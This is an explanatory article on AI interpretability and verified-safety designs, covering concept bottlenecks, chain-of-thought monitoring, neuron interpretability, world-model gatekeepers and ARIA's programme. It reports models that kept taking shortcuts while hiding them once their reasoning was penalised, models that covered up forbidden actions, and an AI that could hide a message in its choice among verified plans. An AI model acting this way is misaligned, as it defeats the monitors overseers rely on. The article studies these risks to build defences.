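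The largest readable models lose little measured capability, though the comparisons are imperfect. Researchers at the drug company Genentech and elsewhere built bottleneck models with up to 3 billion parameters for proteins. These models predict amino acids instead of words, and did so about as well as ordinary models. Proteins suit the method because software can calculate many useful concepts directly from the sequence.

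In February 2026 the start-up Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a text model with 8 billion parameters. It combines tens of thousands of named concepts with others that it learned without labels, plus a remainder that no concept explains. Guide Labs reported that the model performed close to the level of models trained on two to seven times as much text. That would fit Rudin's view that readable models are often as accurate as black boxes. But the models trained on more text also differed from Steerling-8B in design and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much the concept bottleneck reduces performance. The named concepts also explain only part of each prediction, because the unlabelled concepts and the remainder contribute too.

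### Leakage

A concept score can carry information that its name doesn't suggest, a problem that researchers call leakage. Suppose a model must decide whether a restaurant review is favourable, and its only concept is "mentions food". If the developer trains both stages together, the first stage can learn to give favourable reviews that mention food a score of 0.91 and unfavourable ones a score of 0.90. The second stage then calculates

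1,000 × (score − 0.905),

which gives +5 for a favourable review and −5 for an unfavourable one. The model's predictions are excellent. A person reading the scores would see that both reviews almost certainly mention food, and would learn nothing about why the model liked one and not the other.

Koh and colleagues' bird classifier misclassified about 20% of photographs when they trained its stages together and 24% when they trained them separately. Leakage is one possible reason for such an improvement, so a small measured loss of capability can be a warning sign.

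Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would stop the trick in the restaurant example but would also discard genuine uncertainty. If the two stages are trained separately, the first is no longer trained to help the second. Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that information can still leak, because even a probability trained only to predict the named concept depends on other details of the input. The survey describes another design that represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one, to capture different senses of a word, but the list can also hold more hidden information.

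In a related approach, called "codebook features", a network can only build its internal state from entries in a fixed list that it learns during training. People work out what each entry means afterwards, rather than choosing the concepts in advance. This saves the work of labelling, but doesn't guarantee that every entry will have a meaning.

### Written reasoning

The most capable language models write out intermediate steps, often at length, before answering. This text, called the chain of thought, is readable, and the model uses it. Each new token depends on the tokens before it, so the model can write down a partial result and return to it later.

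Hard problems partly force the model to write down intermediate results, because information can pass through the network's layers only once before the model has to choose a token. If a network has 60 layers and each can perform one step of a calculation, a calculation with 300 consecutive steps needs five passes, so the model must write down an intermediate result at least four times. It can do calculations shorter than 60 steps without writing any down.

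Sparse weights and concept bottlenecks reduce capability, whereas written reasoning increases it. The extra text takes more computing time but improves the answers, so competition gives developers no reason to remove it. A person or another model can check the reasoning for signs of deception or cheating. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls this kind of monitoring immediately useful but warns that relying on it completely would be brittle.

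Nothing requires the text to be faithful, that is, to report the computation that produced the answer. The network also passes unreadable numbers from earlier positions to later ones. Waymo's readable list of objects has the same limitation. Even a harmless-looking phrase in the text may affect the rest of the model's work in a way that a reader would not guess.

### Penalties on written reasoning

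A developer who reads a plan to cheat in a model's reasoning may want to train the model not to write such plans. Suppose a shortcut earns the model 1 extra point, and the developer subtracts 2 points whenever the reasoning mentions one. The model now loses 1 point overall if it takes the shortcut and mentions it, and gets no extra points if it solves the task properly. It still earns the extra point if it takes the shortcut without mentioning it, so training favours doing that.

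Google saw this happen by accident in a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). A penalty for shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed fewer shortcuts openly, but it more often took them without mentioning them. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have thought the model had become more honest, even though its reasoning had become a worse guide to what it did.

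OpenAI researchers had produced a similar result on purpose in 2025. They penalised a model for expressing an intention to cheat on programming tasks, and it continued to cheat while hiding the intention. Google cites its accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. This policy limits the use of written reasoning as a safeguard. Developers can read the reasoning to detect bad behaviour, but training against what they find makes it less reliable for detection. Training on the final answer may also affect the reasoning indirectly, because the same network writes both.

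### Reasoning that isn't written down

Written reasoning becomes less informative if models need it less, even when developers leave it alone during training. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that a model's ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

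One possible mechanism follows from the example with 60 layers. If better pretraining lets each layer do two steps of work, the 300-step calculation needs three passes, and the model has to write something down twice instead of four times. The model then does more of the work inside the same layers, where nobody can read it.

Developers can choose not to penalise written reasoning, but they can't forgo better pretraining without making their models less capable. They may therefore be able to preserve this kind of transparency only by accepting weaker models, which they have not had to do so far. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

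Anthropic has seen the same trend in its own models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Reading ordinary models

Researchers can also train an ordinary model and explain it afterwards, which leaves its capability untouched. Gao and colleagues tried a version of this by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translated each layer's activity between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark instead of a double one. A similar test on colons worked less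 well. Gao and colleagues suggest that the sparse model could be limited to a narrow subject that matters for safety, such as deception, which would need less computing than a copy of the whole model.

For several years, most researchers interpreted language models using sparse autoencoders, additional networks that describe a model's activity as a small number of active features from a very long list. The method assumes that neurons are too hard to interpret individually. Its explanations depend on the additional network, which may omit or distort some of what the model does.

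Several groups have returned to studying individual neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the company Goodfire, makes a much stronger claim. It estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function, if strong positive and strong negative activity count separately. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started could explain only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model.

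Cammarata argues that neurons that seem to do unrelated things usually started with one function and expanded to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then the phrase "do it yourself". The essay also reports that the last layer of the original InceptionV1, an image model, had almost no readable neurons. At least 99% became easy to read with later design improvements that engineers had introduced to make deep layers learn better. If this holds widely, some structure makes a network both more capable and more readable, and developers already use it.

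The 90% figure is preliminary, and Cammarata calls the whole argument a working hypothesis. The figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it, and on which jobs count as related. It describes neurons, so it doesn't contradict the finding that only 0.4% of weights passed in Pythia-70m. A neuron combines thousands of weights and can have a clear job even if none of them does. Pythia is also a much smaller and older model, and its weights had to pass a stricter test.

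In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" in texts about password cracking and about the Bible, referring to the program John the Ripper in the first and the Gospel writer in the second. Judged only by the texts that activate it, the neuron seems to mix unrelated subjects. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but these generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

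Even if each neuron in a model is readable, the model may have too many active neurons for a person to read. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe neurons as sparse, predictable units that people can describe concisely. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model must keep active at each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. Between the Gemma 3 models with 270 million and 27 billion parameters, the share of neurons fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one second per neuron, a person would need about 79 hours to get through a single token in the largest model. Most questions about a model concern far fewer neurons, but a person or another AI system still has to find the right ones.

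### Safety work without a complete explanation

Incomplete explanations can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviour that researchers had hidden in a model. Most of the methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge of cyberattacks hid the knowledge instead of removing it, which a test of the model's answers alone could miss.

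Two of the leading laboratories no longer treat complete explanation as the near-term goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure progress directly. A year later, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to break networks down into readable components and explain how they work together. The team now prioritizes work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Others still hope for a system whose important parts people can read in full, and some would put those parts in a separate model of the world.

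Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what was happening inside them when they did. The models' written reasoning may not show this, so the team wants tools that inspect internal activity directly. Tools that translate this activity into ordinary text have made more progress than the attempt at a full account. Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Like a pruned circuit, a translation can give a clear but false account of what the model is doing.

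## AI designed around an explicit model of the world

Some researchers propose leaving a powerful AI system unreadable and building a readable structure around it. The AI proposes an action, and a separate program tests it against a written model of the world before anyone carries it out. Aircraft already have similar runtime guards, but this one would have to contain AI systems far more capable than an autopilot, including some that might try to get around it.

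David Dalrymple and colleagues described the design in the 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, in terms of the quantities in the world model.
- The verifier checks whether a proposed action meets the specification according to the world model, and issues a certificate that other people can check.

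The world model, the specification and the verifier together form what supporters call a gatekeeper. The AI can be a black box, because people need to read only the world model and the specification. The verifier may prove that something can never happen, or that its probability is below a stated limit. A weaker version gives an estimate that is certain to approach a correct limit given enough computing time.

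### Balancing a power grid

Suppose an AI plans which power stations and batteries will run for the next half hour, as cheaply as possible. Large generators turn in step with the grid's frequency, which in Britain is normally 50 hertz (Hz). When a station fails, the other generators make up the missing energy from their own rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. Their rotational energy E is proportional to the square of the frequency f, so a loss of power L makes the frequency fall at the rate

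f·L/(2E).

The world model contains this equation and a range for each uncertain quantity. Suppose the AI's first plan keeps at least 120 gigawatt-seconds of rotational energy in the generators, limits each station to 1.2 gigawatts (GW), and has batteries replace any lost power within two seconds. The specification requires the frequency to stay above 49.2 Hz if any one station fails. In the worst case, the frequency falls by 0.25 Hz per second for two seconds and stops at 49.5 Hz, so the verifier passes the plan.

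The AI then finds a cheaper plan that replaces several gas power stations with solar power, which has no heavy rotor, so the rotational energy could be as low as 60 gigawatt-seconds. The frequency could fall twice as fast, to 49.0 Hz, so the verifier rejects the plan and returns the case that failed. If the AI adds faster batteries that respond within 1.5 seconds, the lowest frequency is 49.25 Hz and the plan passes.

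The world model doesn't have to be exact, but its ranges must include everything the real grid can do, as with the conformant models of aircraft and vehicles. The model can leave out that many motors use less power as the frequency falls, because this only makes the predicted fall worse.

As in Sha's Simplex design, the verifier only has to prove that a simpler backup controller will still be able to take over after the next step or two, not that the grid will be safe forever. If no plan passes in time, the backup runs the grid.

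### A limit on the probability of harm

No plan can protect a grid against every combination of failures, so a realistic specification limits the probability of harm. One way to prove such a limit is to find a function V that gives every state of the grid a number and meets three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every state that breaks the specification.
- From any other state, the expected value of V one step later is no higher than its value now.

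The probability of ever breaking the specification is then no more than the starting value of V. A gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair games has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching £1,000, because a higher chance would make the average outcome more than £1. In the same way, a starting value of 0.001 limits the probability of breaking the specification to 1 in 1,000.

The conditions describe a single step, so a program can check V without simulating every possible future. Finding a suitable V is much harder. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann proposes training neural networks to find V and using a small trusted program to check it. The checker must still cover every state that the model allows, and this same task limits network solvers to small networks in aviation.

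### Scientist AI and data control

This approach requires a world model, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who co-wrote the 2024 paper, has since proposed a system called Scientist AI that would learn one. It would have no goals of its own and take no actions. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would answer questions by weighing the theories by their probability. As a guard, it would estimate the probability that another AI's action would cause harm, and block the action if the estimate was too high.

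Suppose an action is blocked if its chance of causing a disaster is above 1 in 1,000. Under one theory, which has a probability of 99%, the chance is 1 in 10,000. Under a rival theory, which has a probability of 1%, it is one half. A system that used only the likelier theory would allow the action. Scientist AI would block it, because it uses the average weighted by each theory's probability, which is about 1 in 200. Averaging makes the guard cautious where the evidence is thin. But the result is an estimate, and it can't include a danger that none of the theories contains.

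Ullrich and colleagues would analyse the AI itself with ideas from control theory. Control engineers use a system's explicit equations to prove that it is stable, but a neural network's behaviour is only implicit in its weights. Ullrich and colleagues therefore propose general definitions of stability, robustness and sensitivity for learned systems, which researchers would then make precise for each class of system. Researchers studying the stability of AI have mostly examined whether a model withstands a change in the data. Ullrich and colleagues consider this too narrow for systems whose state changes over time, such as a network that plans with a learned world model. Their approach, which they call "data control", gives engineers a common vocabulary, but somebody must still produce the proof for each system.

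### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into developing the gatekeeper idea. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and runs to the end of 2027. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the original plan was to build a gatekeeper and use it in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. ARIA hoped that success would persuade others to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

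The plan has changed a great deal. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills. ARIA then dropped the second phase of its physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because rapid progress had disproved the plan's assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely.

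The programme now focuses on an open-source toolkit that lets many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs while people review them. It has funded more than 20 theory projects, mostly on mathematical languages for describing systems that mix software, physics and chance. The start-up HASH has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes, and begun working with companies to test applications. In September 2026 ARIA was offering rolling funding for teams that build and verify security-critical components.

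Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. A firewall is much easier to verify than a grid, because its code is close to a complete description of what it does. Ammann still wants to verify the control of physical systems, but only as the tools mature.

### Proofs and the physical world

The programme's move towards software fits the main objection to the approach, that people can prove things about symbols but not about the world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or about what would happen if a transistor failed. About half of Mars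 missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. If so, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the 2024 paper's co-authors, answers Dickson and other critics. It accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that a model with wide enough ranges can still support true statements about the world. It adds that a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a safer controller when they disagree. It also argues that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down where people can examine them.

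A monitor is useful even alongside a safety proof, because the proof covers only what is inside the model, and the monitor looks for signs that the world no longer fits that model. One critic who commented on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* approved of monitoring but thought it would be pointless if the guarantee were real, which is a fair complaint about the word "guarantee".

Even a power grid can encounter conditions outside its model. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a power line in England, and a wind farm, a gas power station and many small generators failed in quick succession. The operator had enough reserve to replace 1 GW, but the grid lost nearly 1.9 GW. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and automatic equipment cut off about 1.1 million customers to save the rest of the grid. A proof that the grid could survive the loss of any one station might have been correct,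 but it would not have prevented the blackout because it would not have covered several failures at once.

The AI's search makes such gaps more dangerous. An AI that looks for the cheapest plan the verifier will accept, like the optimiser in the vinyl acetate plant, will tend to find plans that are cheap because the model omits something. For example, if a model wrongly treats two stations' failures as independent, the AI may save money by relying on both.

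### Harms that nobody can model

Dickson's second objection is that most of the feared harms are too complicated to model. The advocates' examples include a machine that makes DNA but provably cannot make a dangerous virus. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and compares meeting the demand to making a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

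The co-author replies that it is enough to check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, because a virus must enter those cells to infect anyone. Nobody has to predict the course of a disease. A virus with 30 proteins and a cell surface with about 3,000 kinds of protein would require checking 90,000 pairs, each in a tiny patch of membrane. The test would also ban some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells too.

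This shrinks the problem, but the answer for each pair would have to be reliable. AlphaFold 3 and similar models often ignored changes to a binding site, so they could not yet supply such proofs. The test also covers only harm that requires a virus to enter a cell, so it would pass a gene that lets a common bacterium make a poison.

Dickson adds that a model is useless without data on the starting conditions. In 2024 Google scientists finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data. The co-author proposes using ranges, as with the grid's rotational energy, but a range has to stay narrow enough to be informative. If uncertainty about a temperature doubles every day, a range of 0.1°C grows to about 100°C in ten days, and a statement covering that whole range would be correct but useless. The co-author therefore limits the approach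 to fields that scientists understand well and that chaos does not dominate.

### Specifications that miss the point

A verifier also can't protect anything the specification leaves out. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. For some harms, Dickson doubts that anyone could write an adequate specification. A genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, so "never misinform" is hard even to define.

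Translating a requirement into formal language adds further errors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations usually followed the rules of the formal language but often had the wrong meaning. An operator might ask for the grid's frequency to return to normal within a minute, but the translation might require only that it return eventually. The verifier would then pass a plan that leaves the grid in danger for an hour.

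The co-author agrees that the method doesn't suit chatbots and says it is meant to get useful work out of AI that is too dangerous to deal with directly, perhaps because it can manipulate people, rather than to give an AI good intentions. Such an AI would deliver verified answers to defined problems without talking to anyone. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked what share of economically valuable work could be done this way. The answer matters because developers earn much of their income from systems that talk to people and write for them.

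A verified answer could still carry a hidden message. If 1,024 plans for the grid all pass verification, an AI can send ten bits through its choice of plan, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The suggested remedy is to require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give the answer or refuse, which conveys one bit. Few practical problems have a single acceptable answer, so designers could usually only limit the number of choices.

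Finally, the buyer of a machine has to know that the proof applies to that machine. Dickson points out that the machine may contain a manufacturing fault or a secret back door, and that a user of an online chatbot can't see the system at all. Supporters propose cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant chips. These could show which program is running, but someone would still have to inspect the sensors and wiring.

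### Cheap proofs

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would help soon enough with models and specifications. The first expectation has come true sooner than most people predicted. The co-author's reply cited a rise from 26% to 63% on a benchmark of mathematics problems as a sign of rapid progress. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents had taken 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long.

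For software, the labour of proving code correct was a bottleneck. The operating-system kernel seL4 has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and its developers needed about 20 person-years to verify it. An American military research programme later put seL4 and other verified components into a helicopter, where they withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers. Few organisations could afford this much verification. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that AI coding agents could now make formal verification practical for much more of the infrastructure that AI companies and others rely on.

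In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), a specialist in formal methods reports using AI to build and verify a complete system, from an application down to the chip design, in five weeks with ordinary consumer subscriptions. The specialist concludes that verification is no longer an overhead at this speed, because it makes large amounts of AI-written code usable. This was one expert's project, and the paper doesn't claim that others would get the same result. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes several companies in the field, including Harmonic, which used its AI agent to fix bugs in a library for arithmetic on large numbers and prove that a faster version gave the same results.

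For physical systems, proof was seldom the main obstacle. The grid calculation above takes three lines, and better theorem proving would not have helped the operator predict in 2019 which generators would fail together. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check with great care. AI can also help with this by drafting models and looking for cases that a specification overlooks. But only evidence from the world can show that a model is right, even when a computer has completely checked the proof built on it.

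Even unlimited skill at proving things would also leave some safe software unverified. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states in its title a limit that follows from Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. For example, a program that tests whole numbers one by one and shuts down a grid if it ever finds an exception to some unproved conjecture is safe only if the conjecture is true. A sound verifier with a fixed set of rules must therefore reject some safe programs. Engineers can work within this limit by writing programs in forms that are easy to verify, but they must then do without the others.

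### Competition over safety costs

Developers have to pay for all this, and if a gatekeeper makes a company's AI slower and more expensive, customers may switch to a rival without one. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but thinks a plan to build such tools instead of general AI is uncompetitive.

*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises an economic model of this problem in which each developer divides its spending between performance, which helps it beat its rivals, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster. A developer with an overwhelming lead can afford to spend heavily on safety, while evenly matched developers spend less. A small lead can be worst of all, because those just behind may cut safety to catch up. When the developers are alike, cheaper computing raises safety only if extra spending improves safety faster than it improves performance.

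Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that such trade-offs are unavoidable. He pictures a dial on an advanced AI, with "more safe but less capable" at one end and "less safe but more capable" at the other. For instance, an AI that waits for a person to approve each plan will always be slower than the same AI without the wait. Ambitious or desperate people will be tempted to turn the dial toward the less safe end. Byrnes concludes that researchers should not reject a safety method merely because it has such a dial, and should ask how much capability the safe setting gives up.

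Some safety features improve performance enough to offset their drawbacks, as written reasoning has in language models. Byrnes's argument needs only one safeguard that reduces capability and that a developer could switch off, and a gatekeeper is clearly one. A gatekeeper can also leave work unfinished. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a "verifier tax" in one study of AI agents that carried out transactions. Blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead the agents to complete their tasks safely.

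A law could make every developer accept the burden of safeguards. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark proposes banning artificial general intelligence that has no quantitative safety bounds, much as countries ban untested drugs. One of Byrnes's readers argued that, for regulation, whether an inspector can tell that a company is using a safeguard matters more than how burdensome the safeguard is. Byrnes agreed that inspection matters but replied that the burden does too, because far more people try to evade an 80% tax than a 0.1% one. Gatekeepers are well suited to inspection because their certificates are made for outsiders to check.

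### Paying only for dangerous tasks

A proposal from 2026 would reduce the cost by using expensive, carefully checked AI only for the small share of tasks that could lead to a catastrophe. If a share p of tasks costs k times as much as usual, and all tasks would otherwise cost the same, total spending rises by

p × (k − 1).

If 1% of tasks cost ten times as much, the total cost therefore rises by 0.01 × 9, or 9%. If 0.1% of tasks cost a hundred times as much, it rises by 9.9%. If every task cost ten times as much, it would rise by 900%.

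The assumption that all tasks cost the same is doubtful. The proposal's example of critical work is developing new frontier models, which takes enormous amounts of computing. If the dangerous 1% of tasks accounted for 20% of the spending, doing them at ten times the cost would raise total spending by 180%.

The scheme also depends on recognising dangerous tasks in advance. Suppose 10,000 tasks in a million are dangerous, and a filter catches 99% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It sends 9,900 dangerous and 49,500 harmless tasks to the expensive system, so total spending rises by 53% instead of 9%. The other 100 dangerous tasks go to the ordinary system. Someone with bad intentions could get more past the filter by splitting a dangerous job into parts that each look harmless, and a routine task may become dangerous only after an agent has started on it.

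The proposal's second method relies less on judging tasks and more on restricting access. Companies protect their bank accounts by giving access to a few trusted people, whom everyone else has to ask, rather than by inspecting every employee's work for signs of theft. Similarly, if only a gatekeeper could send commands to power stations, an ordinary AI could not disrupt the grid directly, whatever its task. This works when causing harm requires a known point of access. It helps less against persuasion or weapon design, where an AI may only need to produce text.

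The arithmetic covers only the cost of running the AI, so it suits safeguards that a developer pays for per task, such as extra checks by other models. A specially designed transparent model, such as a sparse language model, has to be trained in full even if it handles only one task in a thousand. A world model for the grid is also expensive to build, but it can check plans from many AI systems, so their developers could share the cost.
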